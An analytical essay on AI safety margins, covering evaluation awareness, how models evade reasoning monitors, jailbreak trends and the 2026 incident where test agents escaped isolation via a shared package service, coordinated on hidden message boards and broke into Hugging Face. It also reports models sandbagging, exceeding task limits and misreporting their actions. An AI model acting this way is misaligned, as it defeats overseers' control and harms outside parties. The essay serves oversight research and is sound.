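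Several experiments suggest that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who changed how readily a model complied with harmful requests by altering the internal numbers that represent evaluation awareness. Other researchers found that simple classifiers can use a model's internal numbers to distinguish test-like situations from ordinary ones, which offers a way to look for recognition that the model doesn't mention.

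Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) further trained (fine-tuned) models on texts that describe how people evaluate AI. Großmann reports that the models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. Descriptions of evaluations are common on the internet, so ordinary training could unintentionally have a similar effect. But a higher refusal rate inflates a safety score only if the model doesn't become equally cautious in real use.

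OpenAI tried to make its tests of Astra look like ordinary work. It took 54,218 past tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and Sol continue each conversation from the same point. Another language model simulated the responses of the software tools. When a judge model tried to pick the real continuation from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

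A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, 34 times for Astra (0.063%) and 73 times for Sol (0.135%). Evaluation awareness visible in the reasoning can't explain this difference. Even if Astra behaved well in every case where it mentioned a test, its rate in the remaining cases would be only 0.069%. OpenAI also removed all tasks in which either model showed such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. The counts are small, so chance is another source of error. If we treat the flags as independent, the overall reduction of 53% has a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 69%.

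*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that numbers from everyday tasks can't support general claims about a model's alignment. This holds for unusual situations, such as a model finding a way to disable its monitors. But counts from ordinary coding tasks are the obvious evidence for comparing two models on such tasks, provided that the monitor catches the same share of each model's failures. It may not, because a model whose reasoning reveals less could receive fewer flags for the same behaviour.

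Apollo Research tested Astra in six artificial situations designed to bring out deception or sabotage. In one of them, a simulated research project, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort, and this rose to 50.6% at Astra's highest effort. If Astra recognized the research project as a test about that often, this could have hidden about half of its failures, far too few to explain a rate more than 200 times lower than Sol's. But Astra could also have recognized the test without stating this in its reasoning, which could have hidden many more failures. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either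 direction.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects later models to recognise nearly every test unless OpenAI changes its approach. A low measured failure rate would then be weak evidence that a model is safe outside tests.

### What a monitor can read

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and alert people when it finds signs of bad behaviour. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's written reasoning and actions.

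Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that reading a model's written reasoning is a valuable but fragile way to oversee AI. One danger comes from the imperfect rewards described above. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor finds bad intentions in its reasoning, training favours reasoning that passes the monitor, even if the model's intentions are still bad. Großmann cites evidence that such training can lead models to hide their intentions.

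OpenAI measures monitorability by running models on tasks where they sometimes misbehave and counting the share of misbehaving runs that a monitor catches. One monitor sees only the written reasoning, another only the actions, and a third sees both. OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in how often Astra's reasoning contains incriminating information. For many severe and destructive acts, a monitor should be able to raise an alarm from the actions alone. Actions are much less useful for detecting when a model deliberately does badly on a test, because its poor answers look like honest mistakes.

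OpenAI also measured how well models can control their reasoning text when told to alter it, using more than 13,000 tasks. For medium-length reasoning, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-5.5 followed the instructions in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The more control a model has over this text, the less a monitor can rely on it. Astra can also do much more without any written reasoning. OpenAI mentions AISI results suggesting that the length of task Astra can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

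When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, Astra could underperform in tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes carried out simulated sabotage undetected. These experiments don't measure how often Astra would use this ability unprompted. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide its reasoning inside text about something else, so sabotage that requires long reasoning would probably still leave readable traces. However, the range of tasks that don't require long reasoning is growing.

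OpenAI doesn't know why Astra's control over its reasoning increased. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning text during training. The control increased during reinforcement learning, along with the ability to work without written reasoning. If one causes the other, monitorability may decline as a by-product of capability, and avoiding bad training practices won't be enough to preserve it. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was even better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning.

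AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, published in May 2026, draws on interviews with 25 experts and identifies more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. It concludes that existing methods largely work on today's systems but depend on properties that are likely to erode. The experts disagreed about whether models that reason entirely in internal numbers will replace those that reason in text, and about whether it would be enough to watch what a model does and block or undo suspicious actions. AISI points out that developers don't routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so people may not notice when some oversight is lost.

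Classifiers that monitor a model's internal numbers are one alternative. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes experiments in which researchers had models underperform on purpose. In small models, these classifiers detected the underperformance well at every level of difficulty, while monitors that read the output became less accurate on harder tasks. In a larger model working on a more complex task, both kinds of monitor became less accurate. AISI suggests that deliberate failures can be hard for monitors to distinguish from genuine ones, which are more common on difficult tasks.

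### Overseers weaker than the systems they oversee

A monitor may also miss misbehaviour because it is less capable than the model it watches. Joshua Engels and colleagues, including Max Tegmark, studied this in 2025 by treating oversight as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent. They described ability by Elo ratings, which chess players use. In the standard Elo formula, a player whose rating is $\Delta$ points below the opponent's wins with probability

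$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{\Delta/400}}.$$

Two players with the same Elo rating each win half the time. A player rated 400 points lower than the opponent wins about 9% of games, and one rated 800 points lower wins about 1%.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tested language models of different strengths in four games. When the opponent's general ability was 400 Elo points above the overseer's, the overseer's estimated success rate varied more than fivefold between games. It was 51.7% in debates, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about finding hidden enemies), 10.0% in finding a flaw deliberately hidden in a program, and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further against stronger opponents.

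Engels and colleagues also analysed a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller gaps between models make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. In an invented example, the rules give the overseer a 400-point advantage, so it beats an equal opponent 91% of the time. It has a 50% chance of overseeing a model 400 points stronger in one step. With two steps of 200 points, each check succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain succeeds 58% of the time. With ten steps of 40 points, each check succeeds 89% of the time, but the whole chain succeeds only 31% of the time.

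These figures come from games, and general ratings may not predict how well a model would hide a real attack. An overseer can have advantages that don't depend on intelligence, such as the power to cut off network access. For example, the delivery robot's brake rule restrains a network far more capable than the rule itself. But where oversight depends on understanding, AISI has noticed the same problem in practice. It warns that a more capable model can be easier to misuse if it understands disguised requests that a weaker monitoring model doesn't.

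### Safeguards that have become harder to break

Some safeguards have improved a great deal. AISI tests them by trying to find universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that get a model to answer many kinds of harmful requests. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, using requests related to biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the older system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat the newer one's, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

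AISI nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The improvement was much smaller for other kinds of request and for some other companies' systems. It was also smaller for models that anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. In data from a public competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks ($R^2 = 0.097$). AISI concludes that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. Attack methods are also improving, and in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. The hours of expert work needed for one attack may therefore overstate the effort needed for a later one.

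OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports improvements from Sol to Astra in the model itself, without the filters that surround it in use. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for Sol. In OpenAI's tests with malicious instructions hidden in web pages or other outside content, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an 18-fold reduction. The security company Gray Swan ran a similar test with 1,810 attacks of its own and up to 15 attempts per scenario, and the success rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, about a threefold reduction. The two figures measure different things, but the contrast suggests caution about improvements that a company measures with its own attacks.

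The choice of test prompts can also make a newer model look safer than older ones, even when it isn't. Suppose two models each fail on a random 10% of prompts, and developers build a test from the prompts the older one failed. The older model then fails the whole test and the newer one fails about a tenth of it, although they are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges that it designed one of its jailbreak sets to defeat earlier models, so their lower scores are expected. Half the prompts in that set came from an attacker model that hadn't supplied any of Astra's training data. This shows that Astra's resistance extends beyond the attacks it trained on, but the test is still biased against the older models.

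Two safeguards used together can reduce failures less than their separate effects would suggest. In simulated office work with ambiguous instructions, 18.8% of Sol's runs ended in an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment. A written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation reduced this to 8.0%. The same proportional reduction would have lowered Astra's rate from 3.4% to about 1.4%, but the policy lowered it only to 3.0%. Astra's training had presumably already removed many of the failures that the policy prevents. The remaining failures are harder for the policy to prevent, like the difficult requests that get past several filters.

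Another kind of safeguard filters dangerous knowledge out of the training data before training. In October 2026, AISI reported that this filtering was effective for downloadable protein models and left their other abilities largely intact, but that the protection may not survive later fine-tuning.

### Results that point in opposite directions

Several tests examined whether Sol and Astra stay within the limits of a task. The table gives the share of runs in which each model went beyond those limits.

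| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a safety check that has just rejected a command (OpenAI) | 5% | 0% |
| Looks for another way after a warning or denied access (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% |
| Follows improper instructions from other agents on a message board (OpenAI) | 52% | 0% |
| Completes an unauthorised attack on simulated outside software (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

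OpenAI built the tests with the rejected commands and the warnings after it finished training Astra, so Astra can't have learned their answers. These tests are good evidence of improvement, at least in the mostly low-stakes situations they cover.

AISI used language models to simulate a difficult security exercise in which internet access seemed to be on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. It counted how often a tested model completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use. The tested models could not reach any real system, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the rates in the table and says that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack.

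A completed attack requires both willingness and skill. If the two models had been equally willing, each trying in 40% of runs, and Sol had succeeded in 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%, the results would almost exactly match the table. Greater skill probably isn't the whole explanation, because AISI also found more unauthorised attack activity overall from Astra. But it explains how a model can improve on tests of restraint and still do more damage when restraint fails.

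The rate also depends heavily on the instructions. OpenAI's system card gives AISI figures of 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and two in 500 (0.4%) when they more clearly ruled it out. The 12% differs from the published 29.2%, possibly because they come from different sets of runs, so neither should count as Astra's general rate. Astra often asked for permission, and in some runs it went ahead after only an automated reply.

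Astra's reasoning often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. Evaluation awareness would make a model look safer than it is in most safety tests, but here it could make Astra look more dangerous than it is, if Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the environment is simulated. However, AISI notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of real environments as simulated before going beyond their limits.

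OpenAI's next candidate, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests in two respects, according to a *Wall Street Journal* interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, quoted by the blogger thezvi. The model was less honest about which actions it had taken. It also more often went ahead without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. The interview does not give the size of these changes. OpenAI cancelled the release and hopes to train later models from the same base model, which suggests it blames the later stages of training.

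GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted when it refuses high-risk requests. Its capability rose, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of 5.2 points on a test of multi-step professional work. The blogger thezvi argues that equal alignment scores for a more capable and more evaluation-aware model mean that safety is falling behind.

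### Gradual change and sudden failure

In Gao's experiment, the true score declined along a smooth curve, so someone who kept measuring it could have stopped in time. Other changes look abrupt. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberate way in, and asked models to take control of its most protected part. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

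The network had no human defenders, AISI had turned off some of the network's protections for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result therefore doesn't show that AI can break into any well-defended company. But the change from never succeeding to always succeeding happened between two models that OpenAI released two months apart.

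Steady progress can produce such a jump when a task has many steps. Suppose an attack has 30 steps and all must succeed. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the attack about once in 800 attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 4% of the time, at 99% it succeeds 74% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 97% of the time. Testers who record only whether the whole attack worked will see the success rate jump from almost zero to almost 100%. If they also record how many steps each model completes, they can see that models are getting closer to defeating a safeguard.

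The figures for GPT-5.5, Sol and Astra are a weak basis for predicting the next model's results. Control over reasoning text rose from 1.7% to 16.1% to 60.9%, but the next value can't be four times higher, because it can't exceed 100%, and three points are too few to determine where the curve flattens. The models also differ in their training data, rewards and safety training, so capability is only one of several things that changed between them. Some changes also didn't continue in the same direction. Jailbreak resistance improved from Sol to Astra, then fell before OpenAI adjusted GPT-6.2 Astra.

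The measurements depend on choices that testers make. AISI found that allowing agents more computing power changes both how capable they appear and how fast the frontier seems to move. Developers also respond to what they measure. OpenAI is trying to find out whether it can reverse Astra's increased control over its reasoning, and success would break the trend. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment".

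Results from a few models can still show how much a measurement may change from one model to the next. Control over reasoning text rose more than ninefold from GPT-5.5 to Sol and nearly fourfold from Sol to Astra, and the rate of completed attacks in AISI's simulation rose almost fivefold from Sol to Astra. A safety margin that allowed for these figures to double with each new model would have been too small in all three cases.

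## Safety margins in real use: incidents and developers' responses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. That left the test environment's isolation as the main safeguard, and its margin was much smaller than OpenAI had assumed.

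### The break-in at Hugging Face

Each agent worked in a container, a closed-off software environment with its own tools, and network controls were meant to block its access to the internet. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial service that stores software packages, and let the containers fetch packages from there. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says these controls balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. This setup let many agents that were supposed to have no contact with one another reach the same service with the same login.

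The first signs of trouble came two months before the break-in. On 8 May, an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them from the internet, but the attempt failed and left a file behind. Within days, other agents were using such files to leave each other notes. By 26 May, some had found a way to get internet access, and an internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access.

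On 26 June, agents in a hacking test gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and staff traced it to the test, but the on-call responders advised against stopping the test because they saw no need. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory crashed it. OpenAI took it offline, removed the shared login from new work, blocked the flaws it had found, and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July.

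Two days later, an agent used other flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. By then agents had also started a new message board, this time writing messages in the names of folders. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They used flaws in Hugging Face's software and login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and downloaded four private collections of code.

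The agents were trying to pass their test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. According to METR, the agents soon worked out how to generate the secret codes that count as proof of success. However, they assumed that the grading program would also check how they had obtained a code, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have just submitted the codes. OpenAI says more simply that the agents were trying to find the solutions online.

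Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its research systems on 19 July, and the next day staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. By then agents had been reaching the internet for more than ten days.

METR's figures come from a short inquiry in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The inquiry did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's planned remedies.

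### Misconfiguration or greater capability

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that models from Anthropic and Meta, as well as OpenAI, got into real organisations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had misconfigured the tests, and that a malicious software package from one of its models ran on 15 systems. In September, a model that OpenAI was training reached the live internet through a misconfigured DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and sent questions to a public chatbot.

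People had made configuration errors in all these cases, such as giving all the agents the same login and including impossible tasks. More careful engineering would have helped, but the incidents also depended on how skilled and persistent the models were. After OpenAI repaired the known flaws on 5 and 6 July, the agents found another way out within days. A weaker model might have worked next to the same undiscovered flaws for years without finding them.

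Ordinary capability doesn't explain everything either. According to OpenAI, the model behind most of the attack was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. But it had learned to be unusually persistent, and its training had sometimes rewarded it for getting around obstacles. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a certain time stamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent found that its browser ran with unrestricted control of the machine, used this to change the time stamp, and was rewarded. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model.

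Instructions also had a large effect. In preliminary experiments after the incident, the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's consumer products, which the research environment had lacked. This reduction may not hold in other situations, since the experiments used the same collection of hacking tasks.

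Separating these causes properly would require changing one at a time and rerunning the tests. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate such incidents, trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs where possible, and judge whether the planned remedies address its causes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### What a few incidents cannot show

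One break-in is enough to refute the claim that the isolation would hold. But it is very little evidence of how often isolation fails, because a rate needs a denominator, such as the number of comparable test runs. To estimate how often a round of tests leads to a break-in, the July incident should be counted as one event and divided by the number of rounds, not the number of agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if the number was 40,000 (the exact figure isn't public), 3% of them used the message board. Those agents aren't separate events, because they joined after coming across the same board.

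Trends are just as uncertain. Suppose a company reports one escape in the first half of a year and four in the second. Even if the true rate and the amount of testing stayed the same, four or more of the five escapes would fall in the second half about 19% of the time. If the company instead ran four times as many tests in the second half, we should expect four times as many escapes at a constant rate per test.

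The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. After July, OpenAI used improved methods to search records of millions of past runs for similar behaviour, and found cases that nobody had noticed. A company that had not searched this way would have a shorter list but might be no safer. So we can't tell which company's safeguards are best by comparing the number of incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed.

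### How organisations use up a margin

Two theories from the study of industrial accidents describe how organisations lose safety margins without deciding to. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the first in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Rubber rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets. On earlier flights, hot gas had partly eroded some of these rings, which the design did not allow for. Each time the shuttle came back safely, engineers and managers found reasons to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, and they judged the next flight by that standard. Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. It can happen without anyone breaking a rule, because people gradually change what they count as normal.

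The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, criticised officials for misusing the engineering term "safety factor". On one flight, the gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the design called for no erosion. The damage showed that something nobody understood was happening, so nobody could predict how deep the erosion would be next time.

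The second theory comes from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he pictures an organisation's work as moving about in a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if the work crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and an accident happens if it crosses the third. Managers push the work away from the first boundary and workers push it away from the second, so it drifts towards the third. People notice costs and workload every day but usually can't see the safety boundary until they cross it. Rasmussen adds that several layers of defence can make this worse. When one layer fails, the others still prevent an accident, so nobody repairs it.

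Some of what happened at OpenAI fits Vaughan's account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. The advice of 27 June is the clearest example, because staff had evidence that agents were communicating and attacking shared systems, and still thought the test could continue. But normalisation requires people to know about a deviation and come to accept it. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't know about the message board or understand its significance until after the July crash. That is closer to another theme in Vaughan's book, that a large organisation's division of labour keeps information from the people who need it. Hindsight also makes the signs look clearer than they were, since investigators seldom revisit alerts that came to nothing.

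Rasmussen's account better describes how the margin became so thin. A package service and a shared login both save work, but each gave the agents a little more access, which was harmless until a model could exploit it. Longer runs had a similar effect. In some tests, OpenAI allowed far more reasoning than its products do, and the agents that could work longest were the most likely to end up on the message board.

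Running more copies also shrinks the safety margin. If each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out, a single agent will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 30,000 agents succeeds is 95%. If the agents share a message board, the one that succeeds can tell the others how.

Frequent releases leave less time to find such problems. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi observes that OpenAI had a successor to GPT-6 Astra nearly ready less than a month after releasing it, and argues that the release cycle has become too fast. An organisation can also reduce its safety margin by rewriting the conditions under which it has promised to stop.

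### Anthropic's policy and risk rating

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out which safeguards its models need. The old policy committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

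Anthropic's stated reason in the new policy is that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also argued that tests often can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that no company can meet some of the strictest security requirements by itself.

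Rasmussen's theory fits this change much better than normalisation of deviance does, because he describes competitive pressure and Anthropic names competition as a reason. Normalisation of deviance is a poor fit because Anthropic changed its rule openly, in a published document, and didn't claim that the old danger had turned out to be harmless. Anthropic's argument may still be right, since the total risk could rise if a pause by one company merely hands the lead to a less careful one. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

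On its page of policy updates, Anthropic also promises to check a representative sample of the data and rewards it uses in the later stages of training for serious conflicts with the principles it has published for its model Claude. The promise covers only conflicts that Claude can detect, so a blind spot in Claude could affect both the training and the check.

Anthropic's risk rating went from "very low" for Claude Opus 5 to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. If deviance had become normal, we would expect the label to stay the same while the evidence got worse. Here the label changed, as it should when risk rises. Anthropic knowingly accepted a smaller margin by releasing the model, but we can't tell from the labels how much smaller. The risk could have doubled or risen tenfold, so a reader can't add this increase to the next one.

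### Putting margin back

Developers can also widen safety margins. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI says it wanted time to strengthen its safeguards because the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability. It had already paused access to another model, which it had trained for long tasks and was trying out internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that this model failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not covered. Staff turned those failures into new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

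After the DNS incident in September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the cancellation on television as part of the normal course of business, according to thezvi. It would be a good sign if such cancellations did become normal, since a company that never holds back a model probably isn't using its safety tests to make decisions.

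Anthropic also acted, although its new policy no longer required it to. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported pausing riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Later it delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report of 1 December, Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. These pauses are evidence against a simple account of steady drift, but they were voluntary, so outsiders can't rely on another one as they could on a rule.

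A pause restores a safety margin only if the developer changes something before resuming. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) lists stronger isolation for untrusted code, fewer standing permissions and the removal of vulnerable shared services as changes OpenAI made. The company then used its strongest models to attack the new environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that the models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. Finding these holes in a planned exercise is much better than finding them in an incident, but the result also suggests that there are more, and that the next model may find some that these models missed.

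OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which now uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors. For much of the models' activity, simple classifiers first examine the model's internal numbers. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity these classifiers don't flag to a more thorough reviewer, a language model that reads the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI can use this sample to estimate how much the classifiers miss. For example, two real problems in the sample would suggest that the classifiers missed about 40 in total. Activity from training runs for the most advanced models goes straight to the reviewer.

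When OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident, the new system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that this was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Designers who know what happened can easily build a monitor that catches it, so the replay is weak evidence about different attacks. The September incident is better evidence because it was new. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

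The margin here is time. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a serious alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. If the July incident happened again, they would therefore stop the agents about an hour after the escape. In July, the agents needed more than 30 hours after escaping to complete the attack. A model that could do the same work 30 times faster would leave no margin, even with the same monitor and equally alert staff. The margin would also shrink if a model's reasoning contained less for the monitor to read, as Astra's did.

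### Joining the evidence in a safety case

Different kinds of evidence support isolation, monitoring and staff response. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

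A case starts from a main claim, divides it into smaller ones, and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. It should also specify which events would make people reopen it. The invented example below shows what part of a case for OpenAI's test environment might look like.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Reopen the case if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firewall passes only permitted traffic | A proof about its code | Its settings are right and all traffic goes through it | Anyone changes the settings |
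| Models cannot break out of their virtual machines | 1,000 hours of attacks by the strongest model | The next model is not much better at this | A new model arrives, or a model gets out |
| The monitor reports an escape within 30 minutes | Staged escapes | The model's reasoning stays readable | Monitorability falls, or the monitor misses an escape |
| Staff stop a run within another 30 minutes | Unannounced drills | Serious harm takes longer than an hour | A model works much faster |

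In this layout, a proof, a test and a monitor support one conclusion, and readers can see which assumption each depends on. The first assumption was false in July, because traffic could leave through Artifactory, and a setting was wrong in September.

The structure also shows how doubts combine. Suppose each of the four claims has a 1% chance of being false. The first two concern prevention and the last two concern the response, so prevention and response each have at most a 2% chance of failing. Harm requires both to fail. If they fail independently, the chance of that is at most 0.04%. If a single stolen administrator account could open the firewall and silence the monitor, the chance could be as high as 2%, which is fifty times higher. A list of safeguards doesn't show this difference, but a good safety case has to include an argument that prevention and response fail independently.

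In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI says developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

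The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines. They say developers should check their training tasks for flaws, penalise models that exploit the test environment, and store records where no agent can alter them. Developers should also measure how often models recognise tests, and set a rate at which further training is blocked. A monitor should be able to pause a run automatically. The guidelines also include written dissents describing how the run might fail, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

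These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the approach to all stages from research through employee use to public release, with a safety review before each new stage. In the research stage, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, and not yet on the model's good behaviour. It now thinks frontier models can be trained responsibly only without live internet access.

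### Critics of safety cases, and the replies

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without most of the method. In other industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and update it until they retire the system. Much of the AI literature instead describes an argument that a developer writes after finishing the model, to justify releasing it. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because its designers made careful decisions for years, not just because it passed its tests. A case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision the company has already made.

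They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One published template rests its claim that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks directly on test results, with no reasoning to connect the two. That reasoning is needed because a model's failure on 50 hacking tasks supports the claim only if the tasks cover the skills an attacker needs, the testers drew out the model's full ability, and the model wasn't failing on purpose.

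The literature is less one-sided than this suggests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* explicitly covers development, which includes designing and training a system as well as adding safeguards. OpenAI's September guidelines apply before and during training, so they address the objection about timing better than most earlier proposals. A deeper difficulty is that nobody can predict how changing the rewards will affect a model's behaviour nearly as well as an engine designer can predict the effect of a thicker blade. AI developers therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues would presumably reply that this is a reason to record and examine the early decisions more carefully.

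Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three researchers who investigated the July incident, has argued that safety cases worsen people's thinking and that developers should focus on gathering evidence. This is plausible because people whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Feakins's group answers that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development. OpenAI's written dissents might also help, provided the dissenters can stop a run.

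The blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's guidelines but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would give more people a veto, including the board and technical staff. He would also count any attempt by a model to break its limits as an incident, even if the attempt fails. On 8 May 2026, an agent tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory. Under his rule, that attempt would have reopened the question of isolation two months before the break-in.

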